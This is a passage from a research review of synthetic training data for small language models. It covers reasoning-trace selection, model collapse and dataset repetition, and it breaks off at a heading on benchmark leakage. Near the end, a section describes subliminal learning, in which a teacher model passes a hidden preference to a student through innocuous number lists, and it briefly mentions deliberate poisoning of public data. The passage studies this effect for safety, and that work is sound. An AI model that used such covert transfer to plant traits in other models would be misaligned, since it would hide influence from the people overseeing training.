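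The contrast could equally be due to the starting models. NVARC's model had already trained on 3.26 million samples, most of them synthetic, so another hundred thousand invented puzzles might have added little. CHARM started from random values, and its baseline trained only on the public puzzles. BARC's Llama models had not previously trained on generated grid puzzles either. If so, even Re-ARC2 might do little for NVARC's model, which had already trained on Re-ARC.

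Saturation with synthetic data would explain why the new tasks didn't help better than it would explain why they hurt. If the 5-point deficit in the best-matched run is real, something about the new tasks must have interfered with what the model learned from real ones. The corpus also didn't improve a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model that hadn't already been trained on NVARC's puzzles, though that model was trained on the synthetic tasks mainly as written explanations.

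Different evaluation sets are a less likely cause. CHARM's gain was on public tasks whose demonstrations were in its training data, while Nguyen and Trinh used hidden tasks that the model first saw during the test. But public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-2 usually differ by at most 3 points, too little to hide a gain of nearly 19. The size-balanced tasks didn't help on public puzzles either, although this is weak evidence because the released model had already trained on some public evaluation tasks.

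The choice of evaluation set is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, but the evidence can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the starting model, because the model trained on unrealistic puzzles already had plenty of synthetic training, while those trained on realistic puzzles had little or none. Training CHARM on the 12,000-rule corpus would help to separate the two effects, as would fine-tuning NVARC's model on Re-ARC2. For future corpora, Nguyen and Trinh suggest selecting each rule partly by whether it improves results on held-out real tasks, which would test for usefulness as well as novelty.

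## Fine-tuning on selected reasoning traces

SYNTH's pretraining text includes reasoning traces. Developers more often use traces later, to fine-tune a model already trained on trillions of tokens. The fine-tuning sets range from under a thousand traces to over a million, and researchers disagree about how much the extra traces help.

### From a problem to a training example

The model that writes the traces is called the teacher, and the one that trains on them is the student. They can be the same model. Nguyen and Trinh used the following procedure for ARC puzzles, and other teams use variations on it:

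1. Choose problems with known answers, so that a program can check each attempt.
2. Have the teacher attempt each problem one or more times, with a limit on length (48,000 tokens in this case).
3. Discard traces that end in a wrong answer.
4. Discard traces that reached the length limit or gave up, which phrases such as "best guess" near the end can reveal.
5. Discard traces that go in circles. One test was whether a compression program could shrink the text to less than 18% of its size, because repetitive text compresses well.
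6. Keep the shortest one or two of the remaining traces for each problem.
7. Fine-tune the student to produce the trace and the answer when given the problem.

The loss in the last step is the same as in pretraining, except that it leaves out the tokens of the problem:

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem and yₜ is the token at position t in the trace or answer.

A trace can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Nguyen and Trinh later used a language model to review 1,144 traces that had passed these filters. The model removed 16, mostly because they were self-contradictory or off-task.

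### The case for a thousand examples

The claim that "less is more" began with LIMA, a 2023 project on training a language model to answer requests well. The LIMA team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and responses (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). They reasoned that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so a few examples are enough to show it how to respond.

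In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the claim to competition mathematics. They started with tens of millions of problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that much stronger models solved too often, which left 817. They collected solutions from people and several models, and chose those with detailed explanations of the difficult steps and frequent checks of their results.

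The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with 30 problems a year, and on MATH500.

| Starting model | Fine-tuning data | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 100,000 NuminaMath solutions | 6.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThoughts-114k | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | LIMO, 817 examples | 57.1% | 94.8% |
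| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | LIMO, 817 examples | 10.0% | 60.4% |

The choice of problems and the choice of solutions both seem to matter. When Ye and colleagues trained on sets of 500 problems, using past AIME problems instead of easy ones raised the AIME score by 16 points. With the problems held fixed, training on the solutions they rated highest gave a score about 15 points higher than training on the ones they rated lowest.

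LIMO's developers later made the selection more systematic. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), they had three models attempt 2,125 problems, scored the solutions, kept the best one for each problem, and trained on the 800 highest-ranked problem-solution pairs.

### The case for a million

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,000 experiments that tested the selection procedure step by step. In most of them, the researchers changed one step, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

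The source of the problems made the largest difference. Scores differed by 17 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions, and training on the best two sources scored 41.3, compared with 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen. Selecting problems that a language model rated as difficult, or to which it wrote long answers, added another 4 to 6 points over random selection.

Rating every problem with a language model takes a lot of compute. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) found that a model's loss on the first 100 tokens of a trace was enough to identify difficult problems. Its method beat other ways of selecting traces by up to 1.7% and used 91% fewer tokens.

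Checking the answers made little difference. For mathematics, random selection scored 41.6, and selection by a GPT model that verified the solutions scored 40.0. A stronger teacher didn't help either. Students trained on traces from QwQ-32B scored about two to three points higher than those trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, although DeepSeek-R1 itself did much better on several of the tests. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) suggests this may be because DeepSeek-R1's traces often jump to a new idea before following the last one through, and students learn to do the same.

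More data did help. Scores rose as Guha and colleagues increased the training set from 316 examples to 31,600, so they scaled up the best version of each step to 1.2 million. The AIME scores of their successive models show how far this went:

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
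| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The selection procedure also improved between versions, which probably explains most of the last step. The 1.2 million examples cover only about 75,000 problems, because the teacher answered each problem 16 times.

Guha and colleagues also fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO and on a version of s1, another hand-curated set of about 1,000 hard problems. With either set, the model scored lower on mathematics, programming and science than it did with the large OpenThoughts set. Guha and colleagues' results also cast doubt on LIMO's main comparison, because the baseline may have been poorly trained. That baseline, a 32-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained on OpenThoughts-114k, scored 80.6% on MATH500, while five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned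 on at least 350,000 traces, scored between 87% and 90%.

LIMO succeeded with a model more than four times as large, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* reports that the smallest sets of traces work best on larger models. But large models can also use many traces. In *Math Test?*, NVIDIA describes fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter model on millions of generated solutions. The model solved 34 of 50 unseen olympiad-level problems and won a public contest.

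Comparisons between different numbers of traces are hard to interpret because the teacher often changes too. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), 100,000 traces from a new model produced better students than 800,000 from DeepSeek-R1, but the change of teacher could explain the entire difference.

### Many traces once, or a few traces many times

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) varied only how many different traces the model saw and how often it saw each one. They kept the starting model, the source of the traces and the number of training steps fixed. Every run in the table below had 51,200 steps, with one trace per step. The scores are averages over the 2024 and 2025 AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

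| Passes | Different traces | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 8.4% | 15.0% | 17.2% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 29.1% | 33.4% | 36.5% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 25.7% | 37.6% | 38.5% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 22.9% | 36.2% | 38.8% |
| 128 | 400 | 12.4% | 30.4% | 38.4% |

Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating traces during fine-tuning clearly worked better than using more varied ones, whereas in pretraining repetition adds little after about four passes. Scores stopped rising at about the point where the model could predict nearly every token of its training traces. They have no explanation for why memorising the traces accompanies better reasoning.

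Part of the gain came from the model learning to reach an answer before hitting the length limit, since an unfinished attempt scores zero however good its reasoning is. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its attempts after one pass over 51,200 traces, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller set.

These results support LIMO less than they seem to. The experiment didn't include a run with sixteen passes over all 51,200 traces, which would have taken sixteen times as many steps, so it doesn't show that a small set beats a large one when the model trains on both for long enough. Other runs suggest the opposite. With sixteen passes and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, increasing the number of traces from 400 to 1,600 raised Olmo3-7B's score from 26.1% to 35.5%, but with a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher the score hardly changed. More traces are therefore worth having if the teacher is good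 and the developer has enough compute to repeat them.

The 4-billion-parameter model did best with 6,400 traces and lost more than half its score with 400. This is a reason to be wary of advice that a few hundred examples are enough to fine-tune a model of this size.

Kopiczko and colleagues also found that training on traces with wrong answers did no harm. Olmo3-7B scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME after sixteen passes over traces with wrong answers, and 37.3% after sixteen passes over correct ones. The teacher tends to fail on harder problems, and its attempts at those may be more useful to learn from. The result agrees with Guha and colleagues' finding that checking answers didn't help, so step 3 of the procedure may be the least important for mathematics.

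### What pretraining has already supplied

Ye and colleagues explain LIMO's result the same way as LIMA's. In their view, the model already has the knowledge it needs, and the examples only show it how to use that knowledge at length. They point out that Llama 3's pretraining included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, about twice as many as in Llama 2's entire corpus.

Their main evidence is the last row of the LIMO table. Qwen1.5-32B has the same architecture and number of parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, but its pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. After fine-tuning on the same 817 examples, it scored 47 points lower on the AIME. However, the two models' later training also differed, and their final scores don't show how much each model gained.

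*LittleLearner* provides a cleaner test. Further training on solved problems helped models with mathematics they had seen in pretraining, but hardly helped matching models whose pretraining text lacked it.

The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's output also fit this account. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models' token probabilities before and after fine-tuning on traces. The probabilities that changed most were those of stylistic tokens, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored 52.5% on the 2024 AIME with 1,000 further training examples and 51.6% with 2,000.

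If this is right, a thousand examples are enough only because the model learned so much earlier, and LIMO does not show high sample efficiency once that earlier training is counted. A small set of traces also would not make up for a weak base model. The explanation doesn't account for OpenThoughts, though, where a 7-billion-parameter model kept improving with hundreds of thousands of examples, far more than it should need just to pick up a style. At that scale, fine-tuning probably teaches some mathematics as well.

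### Small students and strong teachers

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on solutions to the MATH training problems. One set of solutions had long traces with frequent checking and reconsideration, written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. The other had short, direct solutions by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Student | Long traces | Short traces |
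|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0% | 59.3% |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The smallest students also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, but this difference disappeared in students with 3 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter student did best with a mixture of one long trace to four short ones, which raised its score to 45.9%. The gap was smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that specialised in mathematics, so limited knowledge of the subject may be as much of a problem as limited size.

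Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Valley*, tested whether more long traces would solve the problem. After fine-tuning on 8,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, every student model they tested performed worse than before. Qwen2.5-14B was well above its original score after 16,000 traces, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was slightly above its own after 32,000. Qwen2.5-0.5B had still not recovered after 220,000 traces, scoring 11% compared with 14% originally.

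Luo and colleagues think that small student models copy the style of long reasoning before they learn to do it well. After training on 8,000 traces, the Qwen models reconsidered their own work in about 75% of answers, up from under 5%, and those answers were much longer. Longer answers leave more room for mistakes. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects an error, it will complete ten steps correctly 90% of the time but sixty steps only 55% of the time. On simple arithmetic, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600, and its accuracy fell by 30%.

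Some of this damage could come from training too briefly. Kopiczko and colleagues' models often failed to finish their answers after a single pass over the traces, and training on the same traces repeatedly largely fixed that. But they tested no student below 4 billion parameters, so it isn't clear that repetition would help a student with 0.5 billion.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found a more basic problem with Li and colleagues' experiment. When they added the students' scores from before fine-tuning, they found that most students had become worse, whichever teacher they had learned from, so the comparison had mostly measured which traces did less harm. Li and colleagues had also used only problems that both teachers solved, which removes a strong teacher's advantage of supplying correct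 traces for harder problems.

Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far better than the students, and let each teacher contribute every problem it solved. Fine-tuning now helped on most tasks. Small students still tended to learn more from the weaker teacher when the teachers differed in size (eight of eleven tasks), but not when they differed in trace length (two of ten). If one teacher was much better at the task, its students did at least as well as the other's, and most of the benefit came from the additional problems it had solved. The practical advice is to measure the student before fine-tuning, and to prefer the stronger teacher if it is much better at the task.

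Other researchers try to make traces that suit a small student. *MiCoTA* (2025) merges models to create a teaching assistant that writes traces of intermediate length. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites similar work that creates teachers by interpolating between two models. In that work, students typically do best with a teacher somewhere in the middle.

### VibeThinker

The strongest evidence that a small model can reason well comes from two models by the Chinese company Sina Weibo. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) describes VibeThinker-1.5B, which started from a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and scored 74.4% on the 2025 AIME. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a longer version of the same training method to Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming.

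The team started with problems that had reliable answers or program tests and used them as seeds for new problems. Strong teacher models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept correct solutions that used different methods. The student model trained on the whole collection for five passes, then made two more passes over a hard subset limited to traces of at least 5,000 tokens and problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong in at least six of eight attempts.

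The team next trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in mathematics, programming and science. They then collected correct traces from versions of the model at different points in this stage and fine-tuned on those. They preferred traces to which the student gave a fairly low probability, believing it had more to learn from them, but excluded the least probable ones as likely errors. A last round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions.

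| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | LiveCodeBench v6, programming | GPQA-Diamond, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 41.0% | 29.1% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0% | 62.0% | 76.2% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3% | 80.2% | 70.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |

In mathematics and programming, VibeThinker-3B matched a model more than 200 times its size. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain this, because it also passed 123 of 128 attempts at programming contests held in April and May 2026. It scored 12 points lower than the larger model on science questions, which depend more on stored facts. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can fit into a small number of parameters while broad knowledge can't, which agrees with the measurements of how many facts a model can store.

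The scores measure the finished model, so they don't separate the effect of the selected traces from that of reinforcement learning. The model also relies on long answers and much larger teachers. Still, its performance makes the pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues' results hard to defend. Long traces from strong teachers can work for a 3-billion-parameter student if it starts from a suitable base and trains on enough traces.

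### Self-written traces for ARC puzzles

Nguyen and Trinh tested trace selection on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must first find the rule, unlike mathematics problems, which state what to do. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a reasoning model with 27 billion parameters, which is well above the small range.

They first fine-tuned it to output the answer grid with no reasoning, using 37,201 examples, most of them synthetic. It scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks, about the same as the original model with its reasoning switched off. After further training on the official tasks, it failed all nine test inputs from five of the tasks it had just trained on. NVARC's smaller model does learn to output grids directly, but with far more training samples and test-time training.

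Nguyen and Trinh then had the model generate its own traces. It solved 959 of the 1,076 test inputs in the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks. They filtered the traces and added some for public evaluation tasks, which gave them 1,036 traces with a median length of about 12,000 tokens.

The semi-private score rose from 26.81% with the original model to 44.03% with the fine-tuned one, but most of the gain came from changes to how the model was run. The first run after fine-tuning scored 28.19%. Later improvements made better use of the twelve hours allowed. Every puzzle got a long first attempt before any got a second, and the software enforced the length limit without processing the puzzle again. The model also wrote a Python program after each answer, and the solver gave priority to the program's output if the program reproduced all the demonstrations. ARC Prize had measured the original model at 42.36%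 with no time limit.

A comparison suggests that the traces themselves added little. When each model made one attempt of up to 64,000 tokens at each of 172 public test inputs, the fine-tuned model solved 63 and the original solved 57. The original solved 59 and 64 in two other sets of attempts with a different sampling setting. One would expect this if fine-tuning mostly brings out existing skills, because a model that learns from its own correct answers sees only problems it can already solve.

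Traces from other models seem to have hurt performance. Nguyen and Trinh's last training set had 1,824 traces, a quarter of them from outside teachers. With identical code, the resulting model scored 29.03%, 15 points below the model trained only on its own traces. They didn't test why. The outside traces had a different style, but the new model also thought for longer, so more of its attempts hit the length limit. In mathematics, *Hint Tuning* likewise found that a model's own traces worked better than those of the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

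Training on written explanations of the rules worked even worse. In one experiment, Nguyen and Trinh added 1,284 explanations to the reasoning part of the training examples, all written with the rule already known. The resulting model solved 9 of the 172 inputs, compared with 37 for the model trained on its own traces. The model trained with explanations had apparently learned to state a rule without looking for one. It began 149 of its attempts with "Solution summary", and all 149 were wrong.

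This method would be harder to use with a smaller model. Qwen3.8-27B could generate its own training set because it already solved 89% of the training inputs. A model with 1 to 4 billion parameters that solved only a few would have to be trained on a teacher's traces, and these experiments give no reason to expect such traces to work as well for grid puzzles as they did for VibeThinker in mathematics.

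## Errors, lost variety and hidden traits passed on by the generator model

Most synthetic text comes from a language model, so a small model trained on it can inherit that model's faults. The best-known risk is model collapse, a loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model-written data.

### Fitting a distribution to its own samples

Suppose that heights in a town follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first model is a bell curve fitted to the measured heights of ten people. The second is fitted to ten heights drawn at random from the first, with no new measurements, and each later model is fitted to ten draws from the one before it. In a typical chain, the standard deviation falls to about 5.6 cm after ten generations, 3.2 cm after twenty and 0.6 cm after fifty. By then the model produces heights that are almost all the same,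 and their mean has probably drifted too.

The spread shrinks even though each estimate of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is right on average, because the errors multiply. If one generation underestimates the variance by 20% and the next overestimates it by 20%, the result is 0.8 × 1.2 = 96% of the original. With ten samples per generation, the variance typically falls by 11% each time. With a thousand, it falls by only 0.1%, and the standard deviation takes about 1,400 generations to halve. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, prove that the variance eventually shrinks to zero for any fixed sample size.

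When models train on other models' output, rare content disappears first. A word that makes up one in a thousand tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. A model that copies the frequencies in that sample would never produce the word, so later models trained on its output could not recover it.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. They had it write a continuation of every passage, then trained the next model on the continuations alone, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in later generations. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.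 When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that this setup is unrealistic because new data rarely replaces old data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on the TinyStories collection, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and trained the next model from scratch. The loss on real stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed the same or fell when they were added to all the earlier ones. The larger training set doesn't explain this, because a purely synthetic set as large as the combined one still made the models worse, though more slowly than replacement did.

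Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the difference for linear regression. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. With accumulation, it is multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The data from generation i is only 1/i of the total, so its noise adds only 1/i² to the squared error. After 100 generations, the error has grown 100-fold with replacement but only 1.63-fold with accumulation.

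Accumulating data can prevent collapse without improving the model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulation still produced a worse final model than training only on real data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' image models also got slowly worse with accumulation. The "real" stories they used were synthetic, so their story experiment tests the value of keeping a good original dataset, rather than human-written text in particular.

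Few developers of small models run long chains like these, and even SYNTH's chain has only two steps. For most developers, the faults a generator passes on in a single step matter more.

### A small share of wrong answers

Even in a single step, mixing real and synthetic data can limit what a model gains from more data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study linear regression in which the synthetic answers follow a slightly wrong rule. With plenty of data, the error is approximately

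σ²d/n + p²c²

Here d is the number of inputs, n is the number of training examples, and σ² is the noise in the answers. The synthetic share of the data is p, and c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows, but the second stays the same.

The table gives the error for 100 inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, which Dohmatob and colleagues consider very poor synthetic data.

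| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0200 |
| 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0101 |

Dohmatob and colleagues warn that as little as 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, meaning that the error eventually stops falling as the dataset grows. In this example, a 1% share makes little difference until the dataset is very large.

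The result assumes that the synthetic share stays fixed as the dataset grows, that nobody filters out wrong answers, and that the errors are systematic, since random mistakes would average out. If the synthetic answers are right, c² is zero and the floor disappears. This happens when a puzzle program applies the intended rule correctly, though its puzzles may still differ from the real ones.

The same formula shows why imperfect synthetic data can help when real data is scarce. With 1,000 real examples, the error is about 0.10. Adding 9,000 synthetic examples with c² = 0.05 lowers it to about 0.05, but adding more synthetic examples, however many, would hardly lower it further.

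Dohmatob and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories. Even moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the fall in loss. They predict that loss will plateau for language models, but their experiments did not reach that point. With entirely synthetic training text, models with 166 and 204 million parameters beat one with 124 million up to about 10 billion tokens, but the smallest model did best beyond about 30 billion. Kang and colleagues similarly projected that purely rephrased text would suit larger models less well, so a generator's errors may harm a small model less than a large one.

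### How much checking is enough

A developer who can recognise correct answers can keep the wrong ones out. Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, ask how much outside help a model needs to keep improving on its own output. In each round of their procedure:

1. The model answers every training question several times.
2. A checker keeps the correct answers.
3. Questions with no correct answer go to an outside source, such as a person or another model. At least a fraction β of its answers must be right, but nobody needs to know which ones.
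4. The model trains on both sets of answers, added to those from earlier rounds.

They prove that the model's accuracy on these questions approaches 100% for any β above zero. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/β. With 7,000 questions and an outside source that is right only 10% of the time, their bound gives at least a 98% probability of reaching 95% accuracy after 58 rounds of 170 attempts per question.

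This works because the two kinds of error lead to different outcomes. Once the outside source happens to answer a question correctly, the model starts giving that answer some of the time. The checker then finds the correct answer and adds it to the training data each round, until it outweighs the earlier wrong answers.

The theorem assumes that the checker never makes a mistake, that the outside source stays right at the same rate even as the remaining questions get harder, and that the model reproduces the frequencies in its training data exactly. The last assumption is least plausible for a small model. The guarantee also covers only the training questions.

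Amin and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, using school math problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The outside source was a copy of the original model that focused its attempts on the questions the trained model got wrong.

| Training | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
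| Own answers, unchecked, five rounds | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Own correct answers, five rounds | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| The same plus outside answers, half of them wrong | 43.8% | 31.6% |

Checking the solutions turned a loss into a gain on both tests, and the checked solutions trained the model at least as well as human ones did. The outside answers gave a clear benefit only in mathematics. They are also an undemanding test of the theorem, because the researchers used the answer key to ensure that half were right.

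The result from unchecked data seems to conflict with Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that traces with wrong answers did no harm. A difference in setup may explain this, since their student learned from a different model, while Gemma was trained on its own mistakes five times.

### Subjects without a checker

Amin and colleagues chose mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. No program can do this for a history essay or an explanation of tides, and they leave uncertain or graded judgements of quality to future work. Their theorem therefore does not cover most of the text in a pretraining corpus.

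One substitute developers use is to have a second language model grade the text, but the grader may share the generator's misconceptions, and its errors then enter the data as systematic errors, which do not average out. Another is to base the text on a source, as rephrasing and SYNTH do. The source supplies information from outside the generator, although the generator can still misread it.

Grid puzzles fall in between. A program can check a proposed rule against the demonstrations, but a wrong rule sometimes passes, as some of BARC's did.

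### Good examples that repeat one another

Checking each answer doesn't make a dataset varied. On the MBPP training problems, learning from its own correct answers raised Gemma's single-attempt accuracy from 22.7% to 62.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts fell slightly, from 69.8% to 69.0%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already solve in some attempts. Adding the outside answers raised the share solved within 32 attempts to 83.7%.

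Any kind of generated text can be repetitive. A thousand math word problems about sharing apples could all be correct and well written, but a model would learn nothing from most of them that it had not learned from the first few. To reduce repetition, PleIAs draws random settings for each SYNTH query, and Nguyen and Trinh reject puzzle rules that behave alike.

Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, measured the effect of repetition. They used a 4-billion-parameter model to rephrase web pages and built three pools of equal size, with 1, 10 or 50 versions of each page. They then selected passages from each pool, using several selection methods, and trained a 400-million-parameter model further on them. The table gives the model's average score on eight tests, which was 29.7 before the further training.

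| How the passages were chosen | 1 version per page | 10 versions | 50 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.4 | 29.6 | 28.1 |
| Best of three methods that score passages singly | 30.3 | 28.7 | 28.0 |
| GREATS, a group-level method | 31.9 | 30.3 | 27.9 |
| GMRel, a group-level method | 31.4 | 30.4 | 27.7 |

With random selection, scores fell as the number of versions rose, and fifty versions left the model worse than before. Kimi K2's developers used at most ten versions.

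The three single-passage methods were FineWeb-Edu's classifier, word overlap with a small reference set, and gradient similarity to that set. A passage's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. All three methods did worse than random selection on all three pools, probably because the highest-scoring passages tend to resemble one another. GREATS also favours passages whose gradients match the reference set's, but it subtracts a penalty for similarity to passages already chosen. GMRel trains a separate model to make a similar adjustment.

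The average scores make the advantage of the group-level methods look more secure than it is. With one version per page, GREATS scored 24.2 on SQuAD, a reading test, while random selection scored 9.8. On the other seven tests, random selection was slightly ahead, at 33.3 to 33.0. The pattern was the same with ten versions per page. Each score also comes from a single run. The experiment provides stronger evidence against scoring passages one at a time, which did worse than random selection even when SQuAD was excluded.

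Jiao and Xiong also measured the value of whole groups directly, by training the model on a group for one step and recording how much its loss changed on 128 reference examples. They had built the groups so that the passages in each, tested singly, had nearly the same average value, yet the groups' measured values differed widely. Training on groups chosen by this measure gave an average of 32.0, compared with 31.2 for groups chosen by their single-passage scores and 30.9 for random groups. SQuAD again accounted for nearly all of the lead. Because the groups' average single-passage scores were almost equal by design, choosing by them could hardly have done much better than choosing at random.

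The result was more convincing in reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model averaged 35.2 with problems chosen in groups of 128, 34.2 with random groups and 33.5 with groups chosen by single scores. Most of that lead came from two programming tests.

Testing every group takes a lot of computing. Jiao and Xiong prove that a group's value can differ greatly from the average of its members only if the members' gradients point in different directions. A developer can therefore test just the groups with the most varied gradients and use the scores that take little computing for the rest. Testing a fifth of the groups this way identified 75% of the best tenth, while testing a random fifth identified 20%.

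### Traits that the text never mentions

A generator can also pass on a preference through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
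2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student is the same model as the teacher, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways.

In one of the stronger setups, wolves appeared in 8.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers before fine-tuning and 50.4% afterwards. The fine-tuning data contained no words about wolves, so filtering out such words could not have prevented the increase.

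The instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher chooses. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the transfer depends on the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving those positions out of training mostly prevents the transfer. A student with the same parameters as the teacher can apparently match the altered digits by moving towards the same preference, whereas in a different model those digits would not be linked to wolves. The effect is therefore most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same starting model. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites a report of transfer between different models when the teacher answers a broad range of questions.

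Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. The transfer was strongest with a medium number of additional parameters, weakened with fewer or more, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in 12.9% when they removed the prompt used in training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that some other researchers also find the effect only with LoRA-style training, but see this as a clue to how it works rather than a reason to dismiss it.

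Newer experiments find the effect with traits other than favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that took 50,000 examples to learn. A student model then picked up some of this skill from 11,000 of the teacher's answers to ordinary requests. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trait can pass through a judge's scores alone, even though the student trains only on its own writing. Repeating the process doesn't seem to amplify the effect much. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, seven traits mostly faded or held steady as each student became the next teacher.

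A small model trained from scratch, such as CHARM or the SYNTH models, doesn't start from the same weights as its generator, so its risk of inheriting hidden traits is probably low. The risk is higher when a developer uses LoRA to fine-tune an existing model on text from a sibling of that model. Using a generator from another family, or training all the parameters, should reduce it. Neither step protects against people who deliberately plant harmful examples in public data.

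## Benchmark leakage and skills that do not transfer

Constructed data can raise a small model's test score without teaching the skill the test is meant to measure. The data may contain copies of the test questions, paraphrases of them from a generator model that has seen the test, or so much practice in the test's format that the model learns little else.

### Copied questions

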